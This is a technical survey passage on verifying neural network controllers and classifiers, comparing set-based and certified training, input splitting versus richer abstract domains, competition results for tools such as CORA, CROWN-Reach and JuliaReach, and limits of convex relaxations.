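| Adversarial examples | 83.0% | 0% |
| Intervals | 46.5% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 40.0% |
| Zonotope size | 63.9% | 37.8% |

Adversarial training uses individual inputs chosen to make the network fail, rather than sets of inputs. The resulting network withstood most attacks, but its output sets were far too large for a proof.

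Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to controllers. Their algorithm trains two networks, an actor, which is the controller, and a critic, which estimates the future reward of an action. The controller might misread each state variable by up to ε, so the algorithm encloses all the actions it could take in a zonotope. At the zonotope's centre, the actor learns as usual to increase the critic's estimate. In addition, each action coordinate incurs a penalty of

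(η/ε)·ln(width of the action's range),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving a range earns the same benefit whether it is wide or narrow.

A variant also propagates the zonotope through the critic and penalises the width of the estimated reward. On the navigation task described below, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds with ordinary reinforcement learning, 4.4 seconds with the penalty on actions, and 12.4 seconds when propagating sets through both networks.

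CORA could verify the set-trained controllers for observation errors up to nine times as large as for controllers trained in other ways. Adversarially trained controllers did better than ordinary ones under the attacks used to train them, but their guaranteed worst-case reward was no better.

### The Navigation benchmark

The 2026 competition's navigation benchmark tests whether training makes verification easier. The robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide, centred on the point (3, 3). It must avoid the obstacle, which covers [1, 2] in both coordinates, and be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate after 6 seconds, which is 30 control periods. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

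| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

immrax again treated the controller as acting continuously. CROWN-Reach needed about 26 times fewer pieces for the set-trained controller but was only six times as fast, partly because it analyses pieces in parallel.

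JuliaReach's proof is the most informative. The tool loses the link between state and action in every control period, which reduces precision less when the range of actions is narrow. Set-based training probably helped by narrowing that range, although the results don't isolate the cause.

The benchmark compares only one pair of networks, and CORA's own developers designed the training method, so the typical gain could be much smaller than the factor of 180 that CORA achieved.

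### Training on the closed loop

A penalty on the range of actions can work against control. In the loop x′ = x + u with the controller u = −kx, the range of actions is proportional to k, so the penalty alone would drive k to zero and the controller would do nothing. The reward has to counteract this. A penalty on the range of the next state would instead drive k to 1, because the next set has |1 − k| times the radius of the current one. With k = 1, every state reaches zero in one step.

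Training on the closed loop's reachable sets penalises a quantity closer to the safety claim, but it needs a plant model with usable derivatives. immrax supports this because its whole analysis, including the plant, is differentiable. Its developers have also trained a controller together with a polytope that the closed-loop state never leaves.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) work backwards from the goal. They plan one trajectory and compute a chain of zonotopes along it. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed action leads into the next, whatever the disturbance. They then train the network to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope. Because a suitable action can exist without the network choosing it, they give only a statistical guarantee for the trained controller.

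### One action per cell

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, divide the state space into a grid of boxes and give the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. The controller therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box. The verifier finds that action by running the network once instead of analysing it, whatever the network's size or activation functions.

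The verifier then computes where the plant can go from each box and covers the result with boxes from the grid. In one of their examples, a car's position and velocity start in [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02] and move to [0.11, 0.39] × [0.015, 0.025], which takes four boxes to cover. Repeating this for every reachable box gives a finite graph, which existing model-checking software can search for violations.

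In the one-dimensional loop, suppose the boxes are 0.2 wide and the network outputs −0.5 times the midpoint of the current box. From [0.8, 1] the action is −0.45, and the next states lie in [0.35, 0.55]. After two steps, all reachable boxes lie within [−0.4, 0.4], so ten runs of the network are enough to prove that x never leaves [−1, 1].

The bound never gets tighter. The box [0.2, 0.4] leads to [0.05, 0.25], which overlaps it, so the graph contains a path that stays in [0.2, 0.4] forever, although no real trajectory does. Boxes a tenth as wide would tighten the final bound to [−0.04, 0.04] but would require ten times as many network runs.

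On four standard control tasks, controllers trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones. Finer grids improved performance but made verification slower. As with splitting, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although the verifier needs to visit only the reachable ones.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with a tighter relaxation produced networks about which less could be proved, even though a tighter relaxation proves more about any given network. They used each of five relaxations to train and verify the same digit classifier. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, with higher numbers meaning tighter bounds.

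| Relaxation | Tightness | Proved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals at unstable neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (zonotopes) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations of network and dataset they tested.

If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it can prove everything the looser one proves about any network, so a perfect training algorithm would do at least as well with the tighter one. Good networks for the tighter relaxations therefore exist. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the optimisation fails to find them, and identify two causes.

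A verifier's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1] and a single trainable weight w. The standard version of CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. For w just below zero, it uses slope 0 and proves that the output is at least 1. For w just above zero, it uses slope 1 and proves only that the output is at least w, which is close to 0. The true minimum is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent can't anticipate the jump because the gradient on one side contains no information about the bound on the other.

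The other cause is sensitivity to small weight changes. DeepZ's bounds don't jump, but they contain the ratio u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while DeepZ's bounds change as a quotient of polynomials whose degree could reach about 500 million for a network the size of the cruise controller. Such quotients can have many poor local optima. Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the relaxations, but fixing one problem often worsened another, and no modification beat intervals.

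Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the optimisation instead, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights to smooth out its jumps. On a small digit classifier, this raised the share of proved answers from 90.0% to 91.5% when training with DeepPoly, whose bounds are the same as CROWN's. Training with intervals and ordinary gradients reached 91.2%. For large input changes on colour photographs, intervals still gave the higher share, 25.7% against 22.2%.

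A faster version of the smoothing worked on larger networks. On a network with 1.25 million weights, it proved 59.3% of answers under small changes to colour photographs, compared with 56.4% for the best interval-based method. But DeepPoly was too slow for a network with 17 million weights, on which an interval-based method reached 63.2%.

Intervals therefore remain standard for training large classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as the core of all recent leading methods, though *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that tighter bounds are still preferred for verification. Small differences between training methods deserve some caution, because *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark, found that careful tuning improved almost every method by about as much as new algorithms had. *Rethinking Evaluation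 Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) adds that comparing methods at a single setting can mislead, because each method can trade accuracy for provability.

The paradox may matter less for controllers, which are usually small enough to train with slow relaxations. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) even uses a network's exact output set during training. The choice of loss function also matters. When Koller and colleagues penalised the size of a digit classifier's output set, zonotopes gave 96.1% proved answers, compared with 95.4% for intervals.

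### What the easier proof costs

The main objection is that this training makes the controller worse at its task. On digits, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of proved answers from 89.4% to 94.0% but reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6%. At 0.3, both were lower than at 0.1. Wendl and colleagues' most robust quadrotor controller climbs more slowly and reaches its goal later than the ordinary one. Such controllers can also earn less reward when observation errors are small or absent. Wendl and colleagues reply that users can adjust the penalty, and that moving part of the penalty from the actions to the critic's estimate recovers some of the lost performance.

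A second objection is that training may suit only one verifier, and sometimes it does. On photographs of house numbers, SABR's networks were more accurate than interval-trained ones, but a single zonotope proved only 12.6% of their answers, compared with 46.9% for the interval-trained networks. SABR's networks need a stronger verifier that splits. Jin and colleagues' controllers depend even more on their domain, since a finer grid changes the network's inputs and requires retraining. There is better evidence that set-based reinforcement learning helps more than one verifier. Besides the competition tools, the star-set tool NNV verified the set-trained navigation controller, although it took 32 minutes, and it could not verify the ordinary one.

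Training also gives no guarantee by itself, and there are still trained systems that no closed-loop verifier can handle. Wendl and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated hopping robot, but current tools don't support the robot's dynamics, so they could only test the controller with attacks. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies the method to a robot that acts on camera images, and gives a probabilistic guarantee. It leaves the vision network unchanged, puts a box around that network's compressed output and encloses the resulting actions.

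Finally, a controller trained through the plant's equations may rely on errors in the model, and a proof that uses the same model would not reveal this. Wendl and colleagues avoid that risk in training by learning from observed transitions, but they still need the equations for verification. They suggest choosing a model whose reachable sets contain all measurements of the real system. This makes a mismatch less likely but can't rule out behaviour that nobody has measured.

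## Is it better to split the starting set or to enrich the domain?

If the verifier returns "unknown" and the user can't retrain the controller, as may happen when they have only the finished network, they can split the starting set and analyse the pieces separately, or analyse the whole set with a richer domain. Supporters of splitting point out that errors vanish as the pieces shrink and that computers can process the pieces in parallel. Supporters of richer domains reply that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Most tools now do some of both, so the disagreement is mainly about which to try first.

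### The arithmetic of splitting

Cutting each of n uncertain variables into p pieces takes pⁿ runs, hence the 4,096 runs for four pieces per axis in six dimensions.

How much precision those runs give depends on how the error shrinks with the width of the set. For smooth plants and activation functions, the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the width. If the set has half-width w in every coordinate, one round then turns it into roughly

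w′ = λw + cw²,

where λ is the factor by which the loop stretches or shrinks the set, and c is smaller for domains that fit the system better. With λ = 0.9, the set shrinks only if cw is below 0.1. Suppose c = 0.15 and w = 1. The next half-width is 1.05, and the set grows faster with every round. There are two ways to stop this:

- Halving the width gives 0.45 + 0.0375 = 0.4875, which is 2.5% less than 0.5.
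- Halving c gives 0.9 + 0.075 = 0.975, which is 2.5% less than 1.

Halving the width w has the same effect as halving c, because only the product cw determines whether the set grows. But halving the width in every coordinate of an n-variable system takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 4 for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. In this model, a domain that halves c is therefore better for a six-variable system if each run takes less than 64 times as long.

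Splitting helps more with ReLU networks than this formula suggests, because a piece that lies entirely on one side of a neuron's kink has no relaxation error at that neuron. In the one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, two zonotopes that meet at zero stay exact for any number of steps.

Users also rarely split every variable. In the 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers, CROWN-Reach split three of the quadrotor's six uncertain coordinates into eight parts each, split one in two, and left the other two whole, which made 1,024 pieces. Splitting all six into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces, and at the same time per piece, the run would have taken about ten days instead of 58 minutes.

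The best coordinates to split aren't always those with the widest starting ranges. For the unicycle, JuliaReach split the starting heading, which varies by only 0.01, into seven parts, but didn't split one of the position coordinates, which varies by 0.05. A small error in heading becomes a large error in position after ten seconds of driving. The choice also depends on the tool. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach split the two angles more finely than the two angular velocities, while JuliaReach did the opposite.

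### Refining only where it helps

A verifier can split on a neuron's sign instead of cutting the starting set, as exact star-set methods do. The number of cases then depends on how many neurons are unstable and not directly on the number of inputs, so this kind of splitting suits image classifiers with thousands of inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

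Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input can loosen the bound if the verifier doesn't also restrict the states. In the one-dimensional loop, a single zonotope gives a next state in [−0.75, 0.75]. When the first neuron is off, the next state is x + 0.5·ReLU(−x). If the verifier still lets x range over [−1, 1], the second neuron remains unstable and the result is [−0.75, 1], which is wider than without the split. But the first neuron is off only when x is at most 0, and restricting x to [−1, 0] gives the exact result, [−0.5, 0].

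Much recent work on splitting therefore concerns how to use such restrictions. α,β-CROWN builds them into its linear bounds. In 2025 its developers added a step that removes the parts of a case the bounds already rule out and tightens the neurons' ranges on the rest. Their example, reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, is neural Lyapunov functions, which prove stability by decreasing along every trajectory. For these, the step can cut both problem size and running time by more than half.

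A verifier can also refine the set without splitting it, by raising the polynomial order at selected neurons. The best candidates are the neurons whose approximation errors most affect the safety claim. Suppose one neuron has an error of ±0.1 and changes the gap between two cars by 0.1 per unit of output, while another has an error of ±0.02 but changes the gap by 2 per unit. The first error changes the gap by up to 0.01 and the second by up to 0.04, so the verifier should refine the second neuron first. CORA can refine its neuron approximations automatically, and its developers have used this kind of sensitivity analysis to guide the refinement.

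Refining a single neuron may be enough to prove a one-sided claim. In the one-dimensional loop, replacing the straight strip with a quadratic at only the first neuron narrows the range of the next state from [−0.75, 0.75] to [−0.75, 0.625]. This proves x is at most 0.7 after one step, but doesn't improve the lower bound.

The safety claim can also guide the refinement. The template method of Bogomolov and colleagues derives new directions from each spurious path to an unsafe state. CORA's open-loop verifier instead shrinks the set of inputs that might still be unsafe. Suppose the output is y = 1 + 2e₁ + e₂, with both factors in [−1, 1], and outputs of 3 or more are unsafe. Since e₂ is at most 1, an unsafe output needs e₁ to be at least 0.5, and since e₁ is at most 1, it needs e₂ to be at least 0. These bounds leave an eighth of the original square. If both factors describe inputs, the verifier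 can analyse this smaller set again, with smaller relaxation errors, and repeat until no possibly unsafe inputs remain or it has to split the set.

### Choosing the domain automatically

In 2019, Anderson and colleagues trained a verifier to choose between splitting and richer domains. Their tool first uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, a learned rule determines whether to use intervals or zonotopes, and how many of them to use at once. If the proof fails, another learned rule sets where to split the input region, and the tool starts again on each part. The rules use the region's width and how close the search came to a violation. The researchers tuned them on a set of training problems to minimise running time.

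It makes sense to choose the method separately for each problem. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* compares verifiers by which problems each solves and finds that the leading ones tend to complement each other rather than one dominating the rest. In one category of the 2022 network verifier competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well, but each solved many problems that the other did not.

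Anderson and colleagues' tool analysed networks without a plant. A closed loop makes the choice harder, because a domain that is precise enough for the first control period may lose too much precision over the next fifty. In the closed-loop competition, developers still chose the settings and the number of pieces for each benchmark themselves.

### Analysing the loop from both ends

A verifier can also divide the horizon instead of the starting set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse the first steps forwards from the starting states and the last few steps backwards from the danger or the goal. To prove that the system avoids danger, they:

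1. Compute the forward sets up to a chosen step and check that none of them touches the danger.
2. Compute backward sets that contain every state from which the system might enter the danger in the remaining steps.
3. Check that the last forward set touches none of the backward sets.

Proving that the system reaches a goal requires showing that the last forward set lies inside a backward set of states that are certain to reach the goal. The backward set must be an under-approximation, so it may omit some of these states but cannot include any others. The method estimates such a set from samples and then confirms it with a forward analysis.

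The verifier computes the backward sets as boxes, using integer programs like those for template polyhedra. It starts with the system's whole operating range as the set of possible earlier states, so its bounds on the plant and the neurons are loose. It then computes a box of possible earlier states, uses that box as the new range, and repeats until a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1% or it has done ten rounds. On the attitude-control benchmark, in which a rigid body turns in space, this refinement cut the backward set's volume by a factor of about 200. With the smallest controller, it also raised the running time from 78 to 1,166 seconds.

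The table gives running times in seconds for the largest controller on each benchmark, which has twice as many neurons as the competition's version.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

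One forward run is enough to settle both claims, while FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. Even when its two running times are added together, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the unicycle, but it takes about twice as long on attitude control and almost eight times as long on TORA. FABRIC is probably faster on the unicycle because integer programs get disproportionately harder as they cover more steps, so removing even three steps from the last program helps.

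The results come from discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. The user also has to choose where the two analyses meet, and Akinwande and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work. FABRIC therefore looks most useful when a forward analysis is already slow.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

The best evidence on splitting and richer domains comes from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. Its organisers ran all the tools, which use different domains, on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table gives the running time for each proof and, where the developers report splitting the starting set, the number of pieces.

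| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | no proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.12 s |
| Unicycle | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s, 21 pieces |
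| Single pendulum | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s, 12 pieces |
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |

The quadrotor is the strongest case for a richer domain. Six of its twelve state variables start between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach's proof for a box one-hundredth as wide in each coordinate took about ten seconds. Covering the full starting set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of that size, and verifying them all at that speed would take more than 300,000 years of computing time. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, but splitting would be practical only with far larger ones.

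The double pendulum results favour splitting. All four variables start between 1 and 1.3, and the equations are strongly nonlinear. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found proofs after splitting, while CORA stopped without one after 5.6 seconds. CORA can also split recursively, as it did for the ordinary navigation controller, and a longer run with splitting might have succeeded. Its failure therefore doesn't show that polynomial zonotopes are unsuitable for the problem.

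On TORA with the ReLU controller, splitting with CROWN-Reach was faster than enriching the domain, but splitting with JuliaReach was not. CROWN-Reach split two of the four variables and needed 12 pieces, while JuliaReach split all four and needed 240. JuliaReach's developers say they found it hard to control the approximation error for this controller. On the other two TORA controllers, JuliaReach needed no splitting and was the fastest of the three tools. Those problems start from much smaller sets and cover 5 seconds instead of 20, so the activation function isn't the only difference.

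CROWN-Reach beat CORA on TORA because it averaged 0.24 seconds per piece and needed only 12 pieces, when it could have analysed about 38 in the time CORA took. It lost on the quadrotor because it averaged 3.4 seconds per piece and needed 1,024, when it could have analysed only about ten in CORA's time. These averages already account for running pieces in parallel.

Fewer pieces don't guarantee a shorter run either. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach used about a third as many pieces as CROWN-Reach but took twelve times as long, because each piece took 11.5 seconds rather than CROWN-Reach's 0.3. JuliaReach's developers had set a very small error tolerance for the plant. A looser tolerance would probably have made each piece faster, but JuliaReach might then have needed more pieces.

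On most of the other benchmarks, all three tools finished within about ten seconds, so the choice of domain hardly matters to someone who only wants a proof. It matters when the starting set is wide, the plant is strongly nonlinear or the horizon is long.

### What the running times leave out

The developers tuned their tools for each benchmark. The table doesn't include the time they spent finding good settings and deciding how to split, so a user with a new system will probably need longer than the table shows.

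Better code can also change running times as much as a different domain does. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries between the 2025 and 2026 competitions. On the same benchmarks and hardware, JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for TORA with the ReLU controller and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* had already found that some returning tools were up to ten times as fast as in 2023. A threefold difference between two tools is therefore weak evidence about their domains, though the hundredfold difference on the quadrotor is harder to attribute to code alone.

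The hardware probably put splitting at a disadvantage. CROWN-Reach could have used a graphics card for its network analysis, but the server's published specification lists a 64-core processor and no graphics card.

immrax doesn't appear in the table because it treats the controller as acting continuously. It took only 0.04 seconds on each of the TORA problems with sigmoid and tanh controllers, but those proofs don't cover a controller that holds its action for half a second. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found that this change affected the result on attitude control as well as on the single pendulum. The 2026 results for attitude control are also unclear, since the results table marks immrax's run as a violation and the text describes it as a proof.

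The 2026 competition included no star-set tool. NNV took part in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026, so the newest results don't include a comparison with exact or nearly exact network analysis. The controllers were also small. On a much larger network, bounding the controller would take up more of the running time, which could favour CROWN-Reach's fast linear bounds.

### Verifying networks without a plant

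Splitting has been more clearly successful in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifying networks in isolation. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 claims, on subjects ranging from collision avoidance to image classification. α,β-CROWN came first again and proved or found counterexamples to 94% of them. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds on a GPU with splitting.

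Some of the weaker entries help separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the domain. Agate used plain intervals and split the inputs on a GPU. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline, used CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. The table shows how many true claims each tool proved.

| Tool | Main domain | Splitting | Benchmarks entered | Claims proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | Intervals | Inputs | 18 | 254 |
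| SuperSimple | Linear bounds | None | 17 | 544 |
| nnenum | Star sets | Neurons | 13 | 683 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | Inputs and neurons | 13 | 878 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | Inputs or neurons | 24 | 1,586 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | Inputs and neurons | 24 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without splitting, proved more than twice as many claims as Agate, which uses intervals with splitting. α,β-CROWN, which combines splitting with linear bounds from the same software library as SuperSimple, proved nearly four times as many again. This suggests that splitting and richer domains work best together, and that splitting can't fully make up for a very coarse domain. The comparison is rough because Agate was an unfinished tool that couldn't read some of the problems, SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also uses integer programming and other techniques to tighten its bounds.

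Even here, splitting does not settle every claim. One benchmark comes from a larger test of six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make proofs easier. With 1,000 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 claims undecided, including 14% of those for one of the wider networks.

α,β-CROWN's lead doesn't carry over to closed loops. CROWN-Reach uses the same kind of linear bounds, yet it and CORA did about equally well in the 2026 closed-loop competition. Leaving aside VerticalCAS, which has many small variants, CROWN-Reach proved 11 claims. CORA proved 10, plus the cart-pole claim for a smaller starting set.

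Splitting is harder to sustain in a closed loop than when verifying a network alone, partly because a network verifier can discard a piece as soon as it has proved the claim for it. In a closed loop, the verifier has to carry each piece through every control period, and a piece may grow until it has to be split again. Splitting on neuron signs is even harder to sustain, because the cases multiply from one period to the next.

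The two competitions also reward different kinds of precision. Most VNN-COMP claims require only tight bounds on the network's output, while verifying a closed loop also requires tracking how the action depends on the state. Each piece of the starting set also requires a separate analysis of the plant, and a faster network analysis doesn't reduce that work.

VNN-COMP results are a better guide for claims that can be checked over a single step, such as whether a set of states is invariant, because the verifier can discard each piece of the set after checking it, as it can in VNN-COMP. For these claims, splitting is a sensible first choice when there are few state variables. For a long horizon and many uncertain variables, the quadrotor results suggest trying a richer domain first and splitting only if that fails.

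## How tight a single convex set can be

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Intervals, zonotopes, octagons, template polyhedra and single stars are all convex, but the true reachable set often isn't. Some researchers try to remove the resulting false alarms with tighter convex sets. Others argue that a verifier will always need a non-convex method such as splitting, which covers the true set with several convex pieces.

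### The maximum of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1. The domains give different upper bounds:

- **Intervals give 2.** The difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 1]. Adding y, which is at most 1, gives 2.
- **Zonotopes give 1.5.** The upper line of the strip is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1.
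- **The triangle relaxation also gives 1.5**, because it has the same upper line.
- **One split gives 1.** If x is at least y, the output is x. Otherwise it is y.

The error occurs at x = y = 1, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows 0.5. The triangle depends only on x − y, so it does not account for y being at its upper limit.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how precise a verifier can be if it relaxes each neuron separately. They used linear programs to find the tightest bounds on every neuron's input under the triangle relaxation, and another set of programs to check the robustness claim. No method that relaxes neurons separately in this way, including CROWN and DeepZ, can do better. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on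 a 1,000-processor cluster.

For digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the table gives the share of test images for which a small change to the pixels might produce a wrong answer. It gives a range for the true share where the exact solver hit its one-hour limit on some images.

| Training | Pixel change | True share | Fast linear bounds | Best separate relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
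| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 35.1% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 71.3% | 61.6% |
| For linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| For linear bounds | 0.3 | 59.9% | 66.9% | 60.2% |

For the adversarially trained network, all this computation removed only 18% to 26% of the excess. It removed about 95% for the network in the last row, but that network misclassified 39% of unchanged images.

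Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, although it doesn't apply to convex methods that relax several neurons jointly.

### Relaxing more than one quantity at a time

It isn't even necessary to combine neurons. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relax one ReLU at a time but use the ranges of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. In the example, this gives two more inequalities:

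ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y.

Adding y to the second gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a neuron with 20 inputs, as in the cruise-control network, can have up to about 1.8 million inequalities. But the verifier can find the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so it adds only the ones it needs. On image classifiers, even the fast version of this method proved more than the best possible relaxation that uses a separate triangle for each neuron.

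k-ReLU, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, encloses up to k unstable neurons of a layer in one joint convex region. This helps in the one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, whose next state is x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Separate triangles allow a next state of 0.25 at x = 0, but ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. A joint region preserves this equation, so the next state is exactly 0.5x.

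k-ReLU doesn't improve the bound on max(x, y), as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, point out. That network has only one unstable neuron, so there is nothing to group it with, and the bound stays at 1.5.

Joint relaxation also takes much more computation. A group of k neurons can have 2^k on/off patterns, and a layer with 20 unstable neurons contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. PRIMA (2022) approximates the joint regions to handle larger networks. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that their method was competitive with a k-ReLU verifier and proved more properties in several cases.

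### Quadratic constraints

Another way past the barrier uses quadratic inequalities. A ReLU with input x and output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(x − y) ≥ 0.

Together these force y to be either 0 or x, so they describe the graph exactly. The third inequality isn't convex, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. A semidefinite program replaces every product of two variables with a new unknown and requires the matrix of these unknowns to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of true products would be. This makes the problem convex but reintroduces some error. For max(x, y), these inequalities together with x(1 − x) ≥ 0 and y(1 − y) ≥ 0 give an upper bound of (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21.

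*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach. Smooth activations such as tanh have no exact quadratic description, so the method fits quadratic inequalities to sample points and then proves they hold on the whole graph. On random tanh networks, the standard quadratic constraints gave output ranges 39% to 95% wider than the fitted ones did. α-CROWN's ranges were up to 27% wider than the fitted constraints' on networks with 64 neurons per layer, but often narrower on networks with 16.

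For ReLU networks, the method adds constraints that link blocks of up to ten neurons. It also encloses each layer's outputs in a polytope to tighten the bounds on the next layer. The table gives the range of the first output, averaged over the ACAS Xu networks. The times for the semidefinite programs are totals for computing both bounds on all five outputs, assuming the programs run one after another.

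| Method | Width of range | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, one zonotope | 5,242 | 0.16 s |
| α-CROWN | 373 | 3.1 s |
| NNV, approximate star | 332 | 5.9 s |
| Quadratic constraints, separate neurons | 182 | about 83 s |
| Quadratic constraints, linked neurons | 128 | about 40 min |
| Linked neurons and polytopes | 93 | about 43 min, plus the polytopes |

Convex sets can therefore be much tighter than the usual ones, but they take much more computation. A faster tool, α-CROWN, can use some of that precision, and its ranges became about a third narrower when it received the neuron bounds from the polytopes. When a single semidefinite program fails to prove a safety claim about ACAS Xu, the method still splits the input set.

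### Impossibility theorems

Several theorems set limits on convex methods, and their exact conditions matter.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three labelled points on a line. They prove that for every ReLU network that classifies these points correctly, whatever its size or shape, interval analysis fails to prove some valid robustness claim. The claims include ones about boxes that come arbitrarily close to boxes with the other label.

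For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a limit even when there is a gap between the boxes. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. The network must output exactly the label at each point and have the right sign everywhere within a distance α. For any α above 0 and up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = 0.5. One-hidden-layer networks that are robust on these points do exist, so the failure comes from the interval analysis.

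*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces have at least one network that a relaxation analyses precisely. An analysis is precise if the computed range equals the true range on every input box.

- With one input, intervals can handle every function that only rises or only falls, but not every convex function.
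- With one input, the triangle relaxation can handle all of these and every convex function.
- With one input, a joint relaxation of a whole layer can handle every such function, using a single hidden layer.
- With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails even on max(x, y).

The last result holds for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), so changing the network's design doesn't avoid it. Near some point on the line x = y, every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, replacing the whole network with a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) doesn't loosen the analysis. This is the function from the example, so the same kind of error occurs.

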